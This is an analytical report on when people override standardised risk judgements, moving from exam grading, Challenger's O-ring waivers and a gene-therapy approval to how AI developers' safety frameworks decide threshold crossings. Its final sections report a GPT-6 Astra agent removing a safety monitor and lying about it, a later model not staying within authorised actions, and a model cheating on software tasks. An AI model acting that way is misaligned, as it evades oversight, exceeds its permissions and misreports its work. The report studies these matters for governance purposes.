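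The formula wasn't obviously unfair to poorer pupils either. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) found that the adjustments were similar in size across social groups, with larger cuts for better-off pupils at the top grades and for poorer pupils at lower grades. Ofqual concluded that a better formula wouldn't have been much more acceptable, because people who support a policy in general can change their minds when it lowers their own grade. Before the results came out, 89% of respondents to its consultation had agreed with the aims of standardisation. The theory section suggested that people stuck with false alarms will look for ways around a rule. In England they got rid of the rule within four days, before the appeals procedure had a real chance to correct its mistakes.

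### "A particular weakness"

The 2020 formula adjusted teachers' judgements, whereas overrides let people adjust a standardised result. The closest school equivalent to an override is a rule for assessing the writing of 11-year-olds in England. Under the framework the Department for Education adopted for the 2017–18 school year, a teacher compares a pupil's writing with a list of statements about skills such as punctuation and spelling. The pupil must normally satisfy every statement to reach the standard, but the teacher may set aside "a particular weakness" if there is good reason to think it would prevent an accurate judgement of the pupil's writing overall.

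The obvious example is a dyslexic pupil who writes well but spells badly. The exception isn't restricted to pupils with a learning difficulty, though, and it doesn't automatically apply to all of them. The grounds are therefore almost entirely unspecified, although the teacher must be able to justify the decision.

A rule that requires pupils to meet every statement needs some exception. Suppose there are eight statements, and a pupil who is at the standard has a 95% chance of showing each one in the work that the teacher assesses. If the chances are independent, only 66% of such pupils will show all eight. If teachers excuse one failure for everybody, 94% of these pupils will pass. But the pass rate for weaker pupils, who have a 70% chance of showing each skill, will also rise, from 6% to 26%.

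The Department could get the same result without discretion by requiring any seven of the eight statements. Discretion is useful only if teachers can tell a good writer who can't spell from a weak writer who failed only one statement by luck. Nobody can check how well they do this against a test, because England has no national test of extended writing at this age. External moderators check a sample of judgements, but they sometimes disagree with one another.

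### Who got exemptions in Florida

Since 2002, Florida has required children who score below a certain level on the state reading test at the end of third grade, when they are about nine, to repeat the year unless they qualify for an exemption. There are data on who received exemptions. The working paper *The Uneven Implementation of Universal School Policies* (LiCalsi and Figlio, 2014) lists the grounds. Some apply to children who might not benefit from repeating the year or might be harmed by it, such as those with certain disabilities, recent learners of English and those who have already repeated twice. Others apply to children who can read better than their score indicates. These children can qualify by reaching a set score on another standardised test, or their teacher can put together a portfolio of their work.

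An exemption resembles a downward override. Schools used exemptions very freely, granting them to over 40% of the children who fell below the threshold.

To find out who benefited, LiCalsi and Figlio matched school records with birth records, which gave the mother's education. They compared children who scored just above the threshold with children who scored just below it. Those just below were about 35 percentage points more likely to repeat the year. The two groups could read about equally well, so this difference had to come from the rule.

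The jump was 11 points smaller for children whose mothers had a university degree than for children whose mothers hadn't finished high school. Part of this difference was legitimate. It fell to 9 points after LiCalsi and Figlio allowed for disability, limited English and scores on the alternative test, and to about 6 points after they also allowed for maths scores. The remaining difference was about the same among children in the same year at the same school, so educated families choosing more lenient schools doesn't explain it.

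The published version, *The Uneven Implementation of Universal School Policies* (LiCalsi, Ozek and Figlio, 2019), estimates that scoring just below the line increased the chance of repeating the grade by 14% more for children of the least educated mothers than for children of graduates. If the increase was 30 percentage points for graduates' children, for example, it would be about 34 for the others. The 14% difference is smaller than the 20% in the working paper but still substantial for children with similar scores, and it came mainly from subjective exemptions such as portfolios.

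A portfolio is one of the listed grounds for an override, but the teacher chooses what goes into it, whereas a second standardised test leaves her much less choice. Listing a ground therefore does little to limit discretion if the ground itself depends on judgement. Schools also didn't always keep to the listed grounds. LiCalsi and Figlio cite a study of the policy's first year by Greene and Winters (2009), in which 44% of the children below the threshold moved up anyway. Only 3% did so because of a portfolio, while more than 17% were recorded as "academically promoted", which the rule didn't allow for children with such low scores.

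Graduates' children may have had better portfolios because they could read better than their test results suggested. The other test scores should capture much of that, but not all. LiCalsi and Figlio found no consistent evidence that the effects of repeating the year depended on the mother's education, which counts against the idea that these children had less to gain from it because their parents could help them at home. They think educated parents are more likely to know about the exemptions and to press the school for one, which fits other research on how parents deal with schools.

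Telling families about exemptions may not be enough to correct this. Utter, Westall and Strunk (2023) found in *Following the Letter of the Law* that schools disproportionately held back disadvantaged pupils under a similar law in Michigan. According to K-12 Dive, an education news site, efforts to inform families about their options didn't eliminate the differences. A parent who knows about an exemption may still lack the time or confidence to argue for it.

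### From pupils to AI models

AI safety reviewers face similar pressure from people with an interest in the result. A product team that wants to launch a model knows the system well, has access to the reviewers and can put together its own portfolio of reassuring evidence. There may be nobody arguing as hard to keep the safeguards. If a large company's models get more exemptions than a small company's models with similar scores, the large company may just be better at asking for them. Reviewers could partly reduce this pressure by recording their judgement before they discuss it with the product team, much as Ofqual tried to keep teachers' grades secret until results day.

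Expectations could also affect reviewers. Someone who has seen a laboratory clear four models in a row after cyber alerts may expect the fifth to be harmless, much as a teacher may expect a new pupil to resemble earlier ones. The New Zealand result suggests that a model may also look weak because the reviewer has just examined a stronger one. A company could hide a model's name and maker from the reviewers who judge transcripts of the model's behaviour. An experienced reviewer might still recognise the model, as an examiner may recognise handwriting, but the Israeli exams suggest that even imperfect blinding is useful.

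Reviewers' decisions also depend on the question they answer. English teachers gave each student the grade they thought most likely, and gave too many high grades overall. Suppose ten flagged models each have a 40% chance of being dangerous. A reviewer who asks whether each model is more likely harmless than dangerous will clear all ten, although about four are dangerous. She should instead estimate each model's chance of being dangerous and compare it with the level at which safeguards are worthwhile. That level was about 9% in the earlier example, where one miss was as bad as ten false alarms.

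Bias will be much harder to detect in safety reviews than in schools. Lavy had nearly 55,000 pairs of maths scores, and the gap he found was less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Finding a gap of that size reliably takes many hundreds of cases in each group, and even the largest developers assess only a few dozen models. They also have no equivalent of the Israeli state exam, which covers the same material as the teacher's exam. A safety test usually measures only part of what the reviewer has to judge, so a difference between her conclusion and the score is often legitimate.

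Mistakes also have different consequences. An undeserved A may take a university place from someone else but is unlikely to cause deaths, so England could accept the risk of giving every pupil the higher of two grades. The equivalent for AI would be to release a model with light safeguards if either the test result or the reviewer's judgement indicated that it was harmless. When a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm, it is safer to follow the more cautious of the two. However, this can lead to unnecessary safeguards, and the problem grows with the number of people who can demand them. In the earlier table of five assessors, four correctly rated model A below the threshold, but the model would still get strong safeguards if the fifth could impose them alone.

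## Accident inquiries and case reports of overridden limits

Statistics about offenders and pupils show how often people depart from a standardised result. Inquiry reports and official memos often record the arguments for doing so, which the statistics leave out. These documents cover few, atypical cases, but they can follow a single exception from the first doubt to the final outcome.

### Six waivers for Challenger's boosters

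The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), or Rogers Commission, traced the accident to a joint in one of the two booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup in case the first leaked.

NASA required a backup for systems of this kind. In 1982, tests convinced managers that the joint flexed as pressure rose and that the second ring might then fail to seal. The joint no longer met the requirement, so NASA waived it in March 1983, less than a week before a launch. Two officials said NASA did this so the launch could go ahead, but the man who signed the waiver denied it.

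The designers had expected no hot gas to reach the rings. When gas began to burn them, NASA and the boosters' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, worked out how much damage they could accept. In 1984 they calculated that gas could burn at most 0.090 inches off a ring, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in a laboratory test. On a flight in April 1985, gas burned 0.171 inches off a ring in a booster's nozzle joint. That ring had never sealed, and the backup ring was damaged too.

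Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, responded by imposing a launch constraint, which barred further launches until NASA had solved the problem or had good reason to think it would not recur on the next flight. He then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. His evidence for the waivers was that the leak test had used too little pressure to reveal a faulty ring, and that later rings had passed a stronger test. But the test blew holes in the putty that protected the rings. When NASA first raised the test pressure for nozzle joints, the share of flights with ring problems in those joints rose from 12% to 56%, and after a second increase it rose to 88%.

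Mulloy both imposed the constraint and waived it, and the senior officials who approved launches did not know it existed. In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem, which nobody had fixed. When the Commission asked the Thiokol engineer responsible for the request why he had made it, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said that he refused the request but that staff mistakenly recorded the problem as closed. Challenger's readiness review therefore mentioned neither a constraint nor a waiver.

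The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared this way of accepting risk to Russian roulette, because each safe flight made the next one seem safer. Six safe flights are weak evidence of safety, since if each had a 4% chance of ending in disaster, all six would still return safely 78% of the time.

### The night before the launch

On 27 January Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at the launch site would fall below freezing overnight. The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F (12°C), and it had left more soot behind the rings than any other. In a laboratory test at 50°F, a ring had failed to spring back into contact with the metal within ten minutes. The engineers recommended not launching below 53°F.

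NASA had no temperature limit for the joints, so in one sense nobody overrode a limit that night. The engineers asked for an upward override, and the managers turned them down. The Commission records Mulloy's objection that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. He maintained afterwards that the decision had required no waiver. Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager, argued that the boosters were qualified only down to 40°F. Mulloy replied that this figure referred to the average temperature of the fuel, which was 55°F. McDonald thought this absurd, because such a large mass of fuel stays warm for hours however cold the air is.

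George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Thiokol's managers then asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about 30. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept objecting. A senior manager told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the managers reversed the recommendation. Lund later said they had found themselves trying to prove the booster would fail, when normally they had to show it would work. They had too little cold-weather data to prove either, so the outcome depended on which side had the burden of proof.

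The managers could have made better use of the data they had. They compared only the flights with damaged rings, at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, and left out the flights without damage. According to the Commission, rings were damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage only about once in 300 times.

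That figure makes the danger look more obvious than it was, because it covers only the joints between booster segments. If nozzle joints count too, the Commission's table lists ring damage on ten of the 20 warmer flights, and the odds become roughly one in ten. There was a good case for counting only the segment joints, because their backup rings were less reliable, but nobody had done this analysis before the launch.

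Little about the decision reached senior managers. The Commission found that nobody had invited a safety representative to the teleconference. Late that evening Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme's manager, about the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. Thiokol faxed its new recommendation to NASA, and the next morning Marshall's director understood that everyone agreed. According to the Online Ethics Center, the Commission learned of the teleconference from McDonald. The managers filed no waiver because they thought no limit applied.

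### How exceptions become normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). In her account, NASA's managers accepted a little damage after analysing it, treated that damage as normal, and then judged the next, slightly worse result against the new normal. They did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. They mostly followed NASA's procedures, so stricter compliance would not have saved the crew.

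The testimony contains good evidence for this. Even Boisjoly, who fought hardest against the launch, said some of the test results had been his "comfort basis" for continuing to fly in ordinary conditions.

But not everyone considered the damage normal. In 1977 a Marshall engineer called leaving the joint unchanged "unacceptable". In July 1985 Boisjoly warned in a memo that a failure could kill the crew, and in October a colleague began a report with the word "HELP!" An explanation based on shared habits can excuse managers who received warnings and discounted them.

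The idea is also much easier to apply after an accident. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, says the Commission concluded that managers had failed to prevent "a predictable accident". Engineers routinely tolerate small faults in complex machines, usually without harm, so tolerance alone is a weak predictor of accidents. A more useful warning sign in this case was that the damage had reached nearly twice the calculated maximum. That calculation had been the reason for accepting damage, and flights continued after it proved wrong.

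### A drug that failed its main test

The recent American approval of Elevidys is much better documented. Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys muscle and mostly affects boys. It makes the body produce a shortened version of the muscle protein that patients lack.

By convention, researchers running a drug trial name one main outcome in advance, and the drug should beat a placebo on it with a p-value below the limit of 0.05. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the drug did nothing. The law requires "substantial evidence of effectiveness", which leaves officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) some room for judgement.

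The first placebo-controlled trial of Elevidys, in 41 boys aged four to seven, showed no overall benefit on a scale of movement ability. Among boys aged four and five, those given Elevidys gained 4.3 points and those given the placebo gained 1.9, but the researchers had not planned to test that group separately. Citeline's *Sarepta's Elevidys* reports that three FDA review teams considered this evidence insufficient and recommended against approval. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA centre responsible for gene therapies, overruled them in June 2023 and approved the drug for four- and five-year-olds.

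Marks gave his reasons in *Center Director Decisional Memo* (2023). The disease usually starts to worsen at about age six, so younger boys might respond better. Boys who made more of the new protein also improved more, although he had such data for only eight treated boys. Because the disease is severe and irreversible, he was willing to accept a greater risk of approving a drug that didn't work. The approval was provisional, and the manufacturer, Sarepta, had to complete a larger trial.

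Outside advisers had voted 8–6 in favour after families showed videos of boys who seemed to have improved. According to Citeline's *Let's Go To The Video*, Marks urged the reviewers to consider such videos, but the reviewers did not think they answered the scientific question. Boys of this age often improve on steroids anyway, as those in the placebo group did, so a video of one child can't show what the gene therapy added.

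The larger trial, in 125 boys, also failed on its main outcome, with a difference of 0.65 points (p = 0.24). Among boys aged four and five, the advantage was 1.3 points, about half that in the first trial, and not statistically significant. BioPharma Dive reports that three review teams and two top officials recommended rejection. In June 2024 Marks overruled them and extended the approval to nearly all patients aged four and over, including those who could no longer walk.

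This time Marks relied mainly on secondary outcomes, which he called "compelling". Treated boys got up from the floor 0.64 seconds faster than the others (p = 0.0025) and covered ten metres 0.42 seconds faster (p = 0.0048). He pointed out that the FDA had approved another Duchenne drug based on the first measure. Looking at several outcomes makes a lucky result more likely. If a useless drug is tested on six independent measures, the chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 is about 26%. But both results still pass if we divide the threshold by six, to 0.0083. Marks's case was therefore stronger than the failed main outcome suggests, at least for boys who could walk.

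The evidence was thin for patients who couldn't walk. He had protein measurements from eight of them and arm function scores from six. Those six patients' arms had weakened less than those of untreated patients in a separate study. A year earlier, he had warned that an ineffective gene therapy could leave older boys with antibodies that would rule out a better one later.

A critic in BioCentury's *FDA's different Peter principle problem* objected that a director could now justify approving a drug for a terrible disease with "any glimmer of positive data". Many diseases have unmet need, so it excludes very little as a ground for an override. The larger trial should have been the safeguard, but Marks widened the exception after that trial failed.

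Marks nevertheless kept an exemplary record. He signed and published his reasons, and Public Citizen's *Failed Trials, Yet Full Approval of a DMD Gene Therapy* (2025) quotes an FDA review that openly describes him as "overriding" the review team. Outsiders can check his argument line by line, which nobody could do with Mulloy's waivers. But publishing his reasons did not stop him from overruling his staff a second time.

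In 2025 two teenagers who could no longer walk died of liver failure after receiving Elevidys. That November the FDA withdrew approval for patients who can't walk and added its strongest type of warning to the label. These cases show how a weakly supported exception can harm patients, who took a serious risk for a benefit that nobody had demonstrated in people like them. The deaths are evidence about safety, which Marks and his reviewers had agreed on, so they don't settle whether he was right about effectiveness.

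### Petrov's false alarm

Stanislav Petrov made the most famous override that proved right. He was the Soviet officer on duty at the command centre for satellites that detected American missile launches. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the system reported one launch and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered it.

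Most of what the public knows about his reasons comes from interviews he gave many years later. He said his instructions were to go by the computer, but that an attack with only five missiles made no sense and that he distrusted such a new system. He also said he had thought the chance of a real attack was about even. The written record is poor. He said his superiors reprimanded him for not filling in the log, and that he couldn't fill it in because he had a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other.

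People still disagree about how close the world came to war. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that no single officer could have started or prevented a nuclear strike, because commanders needed confirmation from several sources. If so, Petrov may only have stopped a false report from going further up the chain of command.

His reasoning was sound either way, because he considered whether an attack of that size was plausible, which the computer did not check. Real attacks are also so rare that most alarms will be false, even from a good system. If the chance of an attack on a given night is one in 100,000 and the chance of a false alarm is one in 1,000, about 99% of alarms are false.

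Petrov's success is a poor argument for overriding safety tests, however. Believing a false alarm could have helped start a nuclear war, so the cautious choice was to doubt the instrument. A false alarm about a shuttle joint or an AI model usually leads only to a delay or unnecessary safeguards.

### Overrides that nobody investigates

Challenger's managers misread the temperature data because they looked only at flights with damaged O-rings. Anyone who judges overrides by famous cases makes a similar mistake. Suppose managers at one company waive 1,000 limits, managers at another waive 100, and each group is wrong 50 times. If one in ten wrong waivers causes an accident, each company has five accidents and the inquiry reports would look much the same, although the first company's managers were right 95% of the time and the second's only 50%.

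Successful upward overrides are the easiest to miss because they can prevent the outcome that would have justified them, as closer supervision of offenders can. If Thiokol's managers had stood by their engineers' advice to delay the Challenger launch, nobody would have known that the delay had saved seven lives.

We therefore can't learn from case reports how often overrides are right, but one case can show that a particular failure is possible. With both Challenger and Elevidys, a new result undermined the original reason for an exception, and the person in charge found another reason to continue. The second reason may be good, as part of Marks's was. But if decision-makers had to say in advance which result would end an exception, they would at least have to admit that continuing after that result meant making a new exception.

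## How AI developers decide whether a model has crossed a threshold

Twelve AI developers have published the rules they use to decide whether a model is dangerous, which makes them more open than Mulloy was about his waivers for Challenger's boosters. Outsiders can at least partly see who decides and on what evidence. The rules still leave the decision-makers a lot of freedom, some of which is easy to miss on a first reading.

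### From scores to a determination at OpenAI

The procedure in the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) covers any new or updated release that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an earlier report on safeguards already addresses the risk. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the procedure applies, which requires judgement before any testing begins.

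Staff then run automated tests, each with its own indicative threshold. They test the model on its most powerful settings, using a version that almost never refuses a request, because a determined attacker might find a way past the refusals. OpenAI treats the score as a lower bound, since users may later find better ways to get results from the model. A score just below the threshold is therefore not very reassuring, but the procedure doesn't require anyone to investigate it.

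Staff put the scores into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to read them, and send it to the Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", which might involve outside testers, expert consultations or laboratory studies in biology.

OpenAI describes the second option, clearing the model, only for a model that stayed below its indicative thresholds. On a strict reading, the group can't clear a model that crossed one. It has to accept the warning or order a deep dive, and any downward override then depends on new evidence, as recommended in the theory section. But OpenAI presents the three options as examples and says determinations reflect "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so the group can probably clear a model on any grounds it finds convincing.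 The only example OpenAI gives of such grounds is information about how sound the test methods were, which the earlier calculations showed to be a weak reason for clearing a model.

Developers also have to interpret the capability thresholds. A system reaches OpenAI's Critical level for speeding up AI research if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. The second definition is easier to check, but OpenAI calls it a lagging indicator. If the pace had to last three months, the system would make as much progress as 15 months at the 2024 rate before anybody could confirm that it had crossed the threshold.

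Some of the required safeguards are ambiguous as well. If a model reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment (the model causing harm on its own initiative) before using the model internally on a large scale. The description of the risk next to this requirement mentions such harm "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long plan without direction. The safeguards could therefore be compulsory for every model at High, or only for those that are also highly autonomous. OpenAI has no formal threshold for autonomy, so on the second reading somebody has to judge whether the requirement applies. Another table in the document gives some support to the first reading, because it lists a report on misalignment safeguards for any model at High or Critical, though only as a potential response. The wording began to matter in February 2026,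 when OpenAI first treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity.

### Who has the last word

Once a model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report, on safeguards, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards that address each one, how well these work and how much risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or recommend stronger safeguards or a more limited release. A commentary from the time, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, approves of the general direction of the safeguards against misuse but says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

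The group only makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. Managers at Thiokol similarly had the final say over their engineers' recommendations on the night before the Challenger launch. OpenAI has some protections that Thiokol's engineers lacked: it records the group's decisions and reasons, employees can ask for a summary, and anyone on the staff can report a suspected breach of the framework.

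OpenAI promises to publish what it tested, the results and its reasoning for releasing a major model. It does not specifically promise to publish disagreements between its Safety Advisory Group and its leadership, so outsiders can't tell how often the leadership rejects the group's advice, or whether it usually does so to add safeguards or to remove them.

These rules may soon change. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework* reports. It does not appear to have published the new version by the end of November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from that month, describes some new practices, including a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. It also mentions safety cases, which are structured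 arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe.

According to the post, determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. Under the 2025 framework, the group reviews the Capabilities Report for every covered model. Only the new framework can show whether the post's wording means weaker oversight or just reflects that there are now many more decisions during development than one committee can handle.

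OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements such as those of the EU AI Act. It overlaps with the older Preparedness Framework, but the two may define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

### When a competitor releases first

The framework has one exception with stated grounds, known as the marginal-risk clause. It applies if another company develops or releases a model at High or Critical without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post that introduced the clause, the company promises first to confirm rigorously that the risk has really changed. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, on three conditions:

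1. it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
2. it publicly acknowledges the adjustment;
3. it keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other company's, and shares information to support this claim.

There is a respectable argument for the clause. If attackers can already get the same help from a less guarded model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm but still burden honest users. A miss therefore does less harm, which lowers C in the earlier calculations and makes a downward override easier to justify. The second condition is also stricter than anything OpenAI requires for holistic judgement, because OpenAI has to announce the adjustment, which lets other people criticise it.

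But the argument works less well when several companies use it. Suppose a careless release raises the total risk to 100 units, and five other developers then relax their safeguards one after another. If each regards an increase of up to 5% as not meaningful, the total can reach about 128, even though each has met the first condition. All five could also meet the third, because it only requires each to be more protective than the company that made the careless release. NASA's managers made a similar mistake when they compared each new level of damage with the last one they had accepted. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it.

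Competitors also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models. The three conditions for adjusting the required level of safeguards don't obviously apply to a finding that the planned safeguards are good enough because so much risk already exists. If OpenAI ever reasons this way, it might not tell the public.

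### Google and Anthropic

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026), which sets out the rules Google DeepMind follows, gives less detail about who decides. A model that reaches a capability threshold can go on general release only after "the appropriate governance function" has found the remaining risk acceptable. Google says it has clearly defined everybody's responsibilities, but does not name this body or say who sits on it. Google also admits that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

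Google's alert thresholds may draw on experts' assessments as well as test results, so even an alert can depend partly on judgement. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the capability threshold and draw up a response. If they conclude that the model is still far from the capability threshold and the risk is acceptable, the response may include changing the alert threshold, so an override for one model can directly change the threshold for all later ones.

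This rule has some merit, because an alert that every new model triggers, as recent ones did with the cyber alert, doesn't help identify the dangerous ones. But it also lets the people who dismissed a warning change the threshold so that they don't get it again. Having someone else approve the new threshold would be a sensible precaution.

Google's approach to competitors' models is looser than OpenAI's. When deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, Google considers what other public models can do and how well their makers protect them. It reasons that if similarly capable models have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. Google does not require itself to announce that it has relied on this argument or to stay ahead of the other company.

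Google's rules on model theft are similar. They recommend a security level for each threshold, but Google can accept a lower one if it judges that level adequate, for example because it matches what other developers do, or if it thinks the benefits of publishing the model outweigh the risks. These exceptions are so broad that the recommended level serves more as a starting point for discussion than as a requirement.

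To judge whether a model has crossed a threshold for AI research, Google uses its own experience as evidence. It argues that it would notice if its models were speeding up progress, because outsiders are unlikely to put much more effort into this research than it does. A model meets Google's first threshold in this area only if it has already been used to accelerate AI development and has made progress substantially faster. Like OpenAI's lagging indicator, this evidence is solid but available only after the speed-up has happened. It also comes mainly from the company's own researchers.

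Anthropic has been more specific about responsibility. In the study described below, it was the only one of 12 developers to document in detail a role like a dedicated executive risk officer. But its rules have also moved towards discretion. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. All three companies allow a rival's behaviour to change how they handle a dangerous model. OpenAI is the most explicit about the conditions, at least in its marginal-risk clause.

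### What twelve frameworks commit developers to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest study of this kind of language. It scores the published frameworks of 12 developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, it gives the relevant quotations, the reasons for the score and a suggestion for improvement.

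Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company could have scored 54% by copying the best existing practice on every criterion. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, because the limits relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable definitions.

Stelling and colleagues found that most of the 12 developers they studied used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing major steps, including pausing development. It was often unclear who made the final decision or could veto it. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which the researchers think could let standards fall across the industry. Seven developers scored zero on involving internal auditors.

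The researchers checked whether each commitment was present, without judging its quality, so a low score does not prove that a company makes bad decisions. They acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement. They all worked for SaferAI, an organisation that promotes stricter risk management, and one of them had led the work on the standard they used. They accept that discretion may be pragmatic while the science is uncertain. But a regulator has almost no way to check whether a company has kept a promise to act "as appropriate".

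A framework describes what a company intends to do. To find out what it did, outsiders mostly depend on the reports it publishes with each model, and the company chooses what goes into them. Suppose a model's answers vary so much that it has an even chance of crossing an indicative threshold each time staff run the test. If they ran it five times and reported only the lowest score, that score would be below the threshold 97% of the time. Nothing cited here shows that any developer does this, but readers could not tell such a report from an honest one. A report also would not normally reveal that a team had argued for a stricter determination and lost, or that staff had seen early results before they set the threshold.

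### Treating a model as dangerous without proof

Developers sometimes decide against their own commercial interest. In 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can carry out computer tasks by itself, as High capability in biology as a precaution. It did the same with GPT-5.3-Codex in cybersecurity. In both cases it applied the safeguards for High without having established that the model had reached that level.

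The earlier calculations support this approach, since safeguards are justified once the chance of danger reaches 9% at C = 10, or 2% at C = 50. Waiting for proof would leave many dangerous models without safeguards. The weakness is that developers describe such cases with the phrase "cannot rule out", which doesn't specify a probability. One committee might use it for a 2% chance and another for a 40% chance, and nobody could tell which from the announcement.

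A harder case was Astra, which OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI used the phrase about this model in August 2026, when Critical capability in cybersecurity was in question. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company called this a preliminary assessment, made in the same way as its earlier decisions about biology. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI determined that Astra had reached Critical, making it the first OpenAI model to receive this designation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

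OpenAI needs adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI nevertheless began to release Astra in September.

OpenAI's public justification was that stronger safeguards were now in place. Some of them dated from the preliminary assessment in August. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and moved development into isolated environments with restricted network access. It also paused two weeks of training intended to prepare models for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Amelia Glaese, who leads safety research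 at the company, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that work would stay paused until it met the requirements. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs.

Whether OpenAI kept to its framework depends on how the clause is read. It requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, so a company that specifies them before making the determination never has to stop completely. On that reading OpenAI followed the rule, and the August pauses were a reasonable way to handle a model that might turn out to be Critical. A stricter reader could object that the 2025 framework contains no Critical standard for the safeguards to meet. OpenAI had to write that standard and then conclude that its safeguards met it,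 within a few weeks and with a major product waiting.

In the 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached Critical. When it announced the determination on Astra, it still linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI had not promised an update, but the first Critical determination took place under rules it had expected to update by then.

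Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a different kind of reason for wanting a general release, saying it was not a good strategy to keep powerful models for "a chosen few". He may be right, and wide access to a model that finds security flaws can help defenders. But the instruction to halt at Critical makes no exception for a model's benefits.

Events after the release raise some doubt about the safeguards. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*, OpenAI disclosed in October that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it. One incident doesn't show that the decision to release was wrong, since no safeguard works every time, and OpenAI reported it voluntarily. But safeguards against misalignment are supposed to catch this kind of behaviour.

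OpenAI then held back the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) gives a more specific reason, that the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. This reason concerns the model's behaviour, whereas capability thresholds concern what a model is able to do. OpenAI might have simply applied its rule that safeguards must be sufficient, or senior staff might have decided to be stricter than the rule required. Outsiders can't classify the decision as an override without knowing what decision the test results required. Either way, the company gave up a planned release, which is decent evidence that its safety staff can prevail in internal disagreements.

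### Scores that need interpreting

Developers cannot always decide by score alone, because the same model can have more than one defensible score. METR found this when it estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on long software tasks. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted runs in which the model had cheated.

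The largest figure is about 24 times the smallest. With an indicative threshold of 40 hours, the model would have been well below the threshold on one count and far above it on another. The right way to count a run in which the model cheated depends on what the assessors are worried about. Giving no credit seems natural when the model did not do the task. In an assessment of hacking ability, however, cheating can be a result in its own right, because a model that breaks the rules of a test has sometimes found a weakness in the software that runs it.

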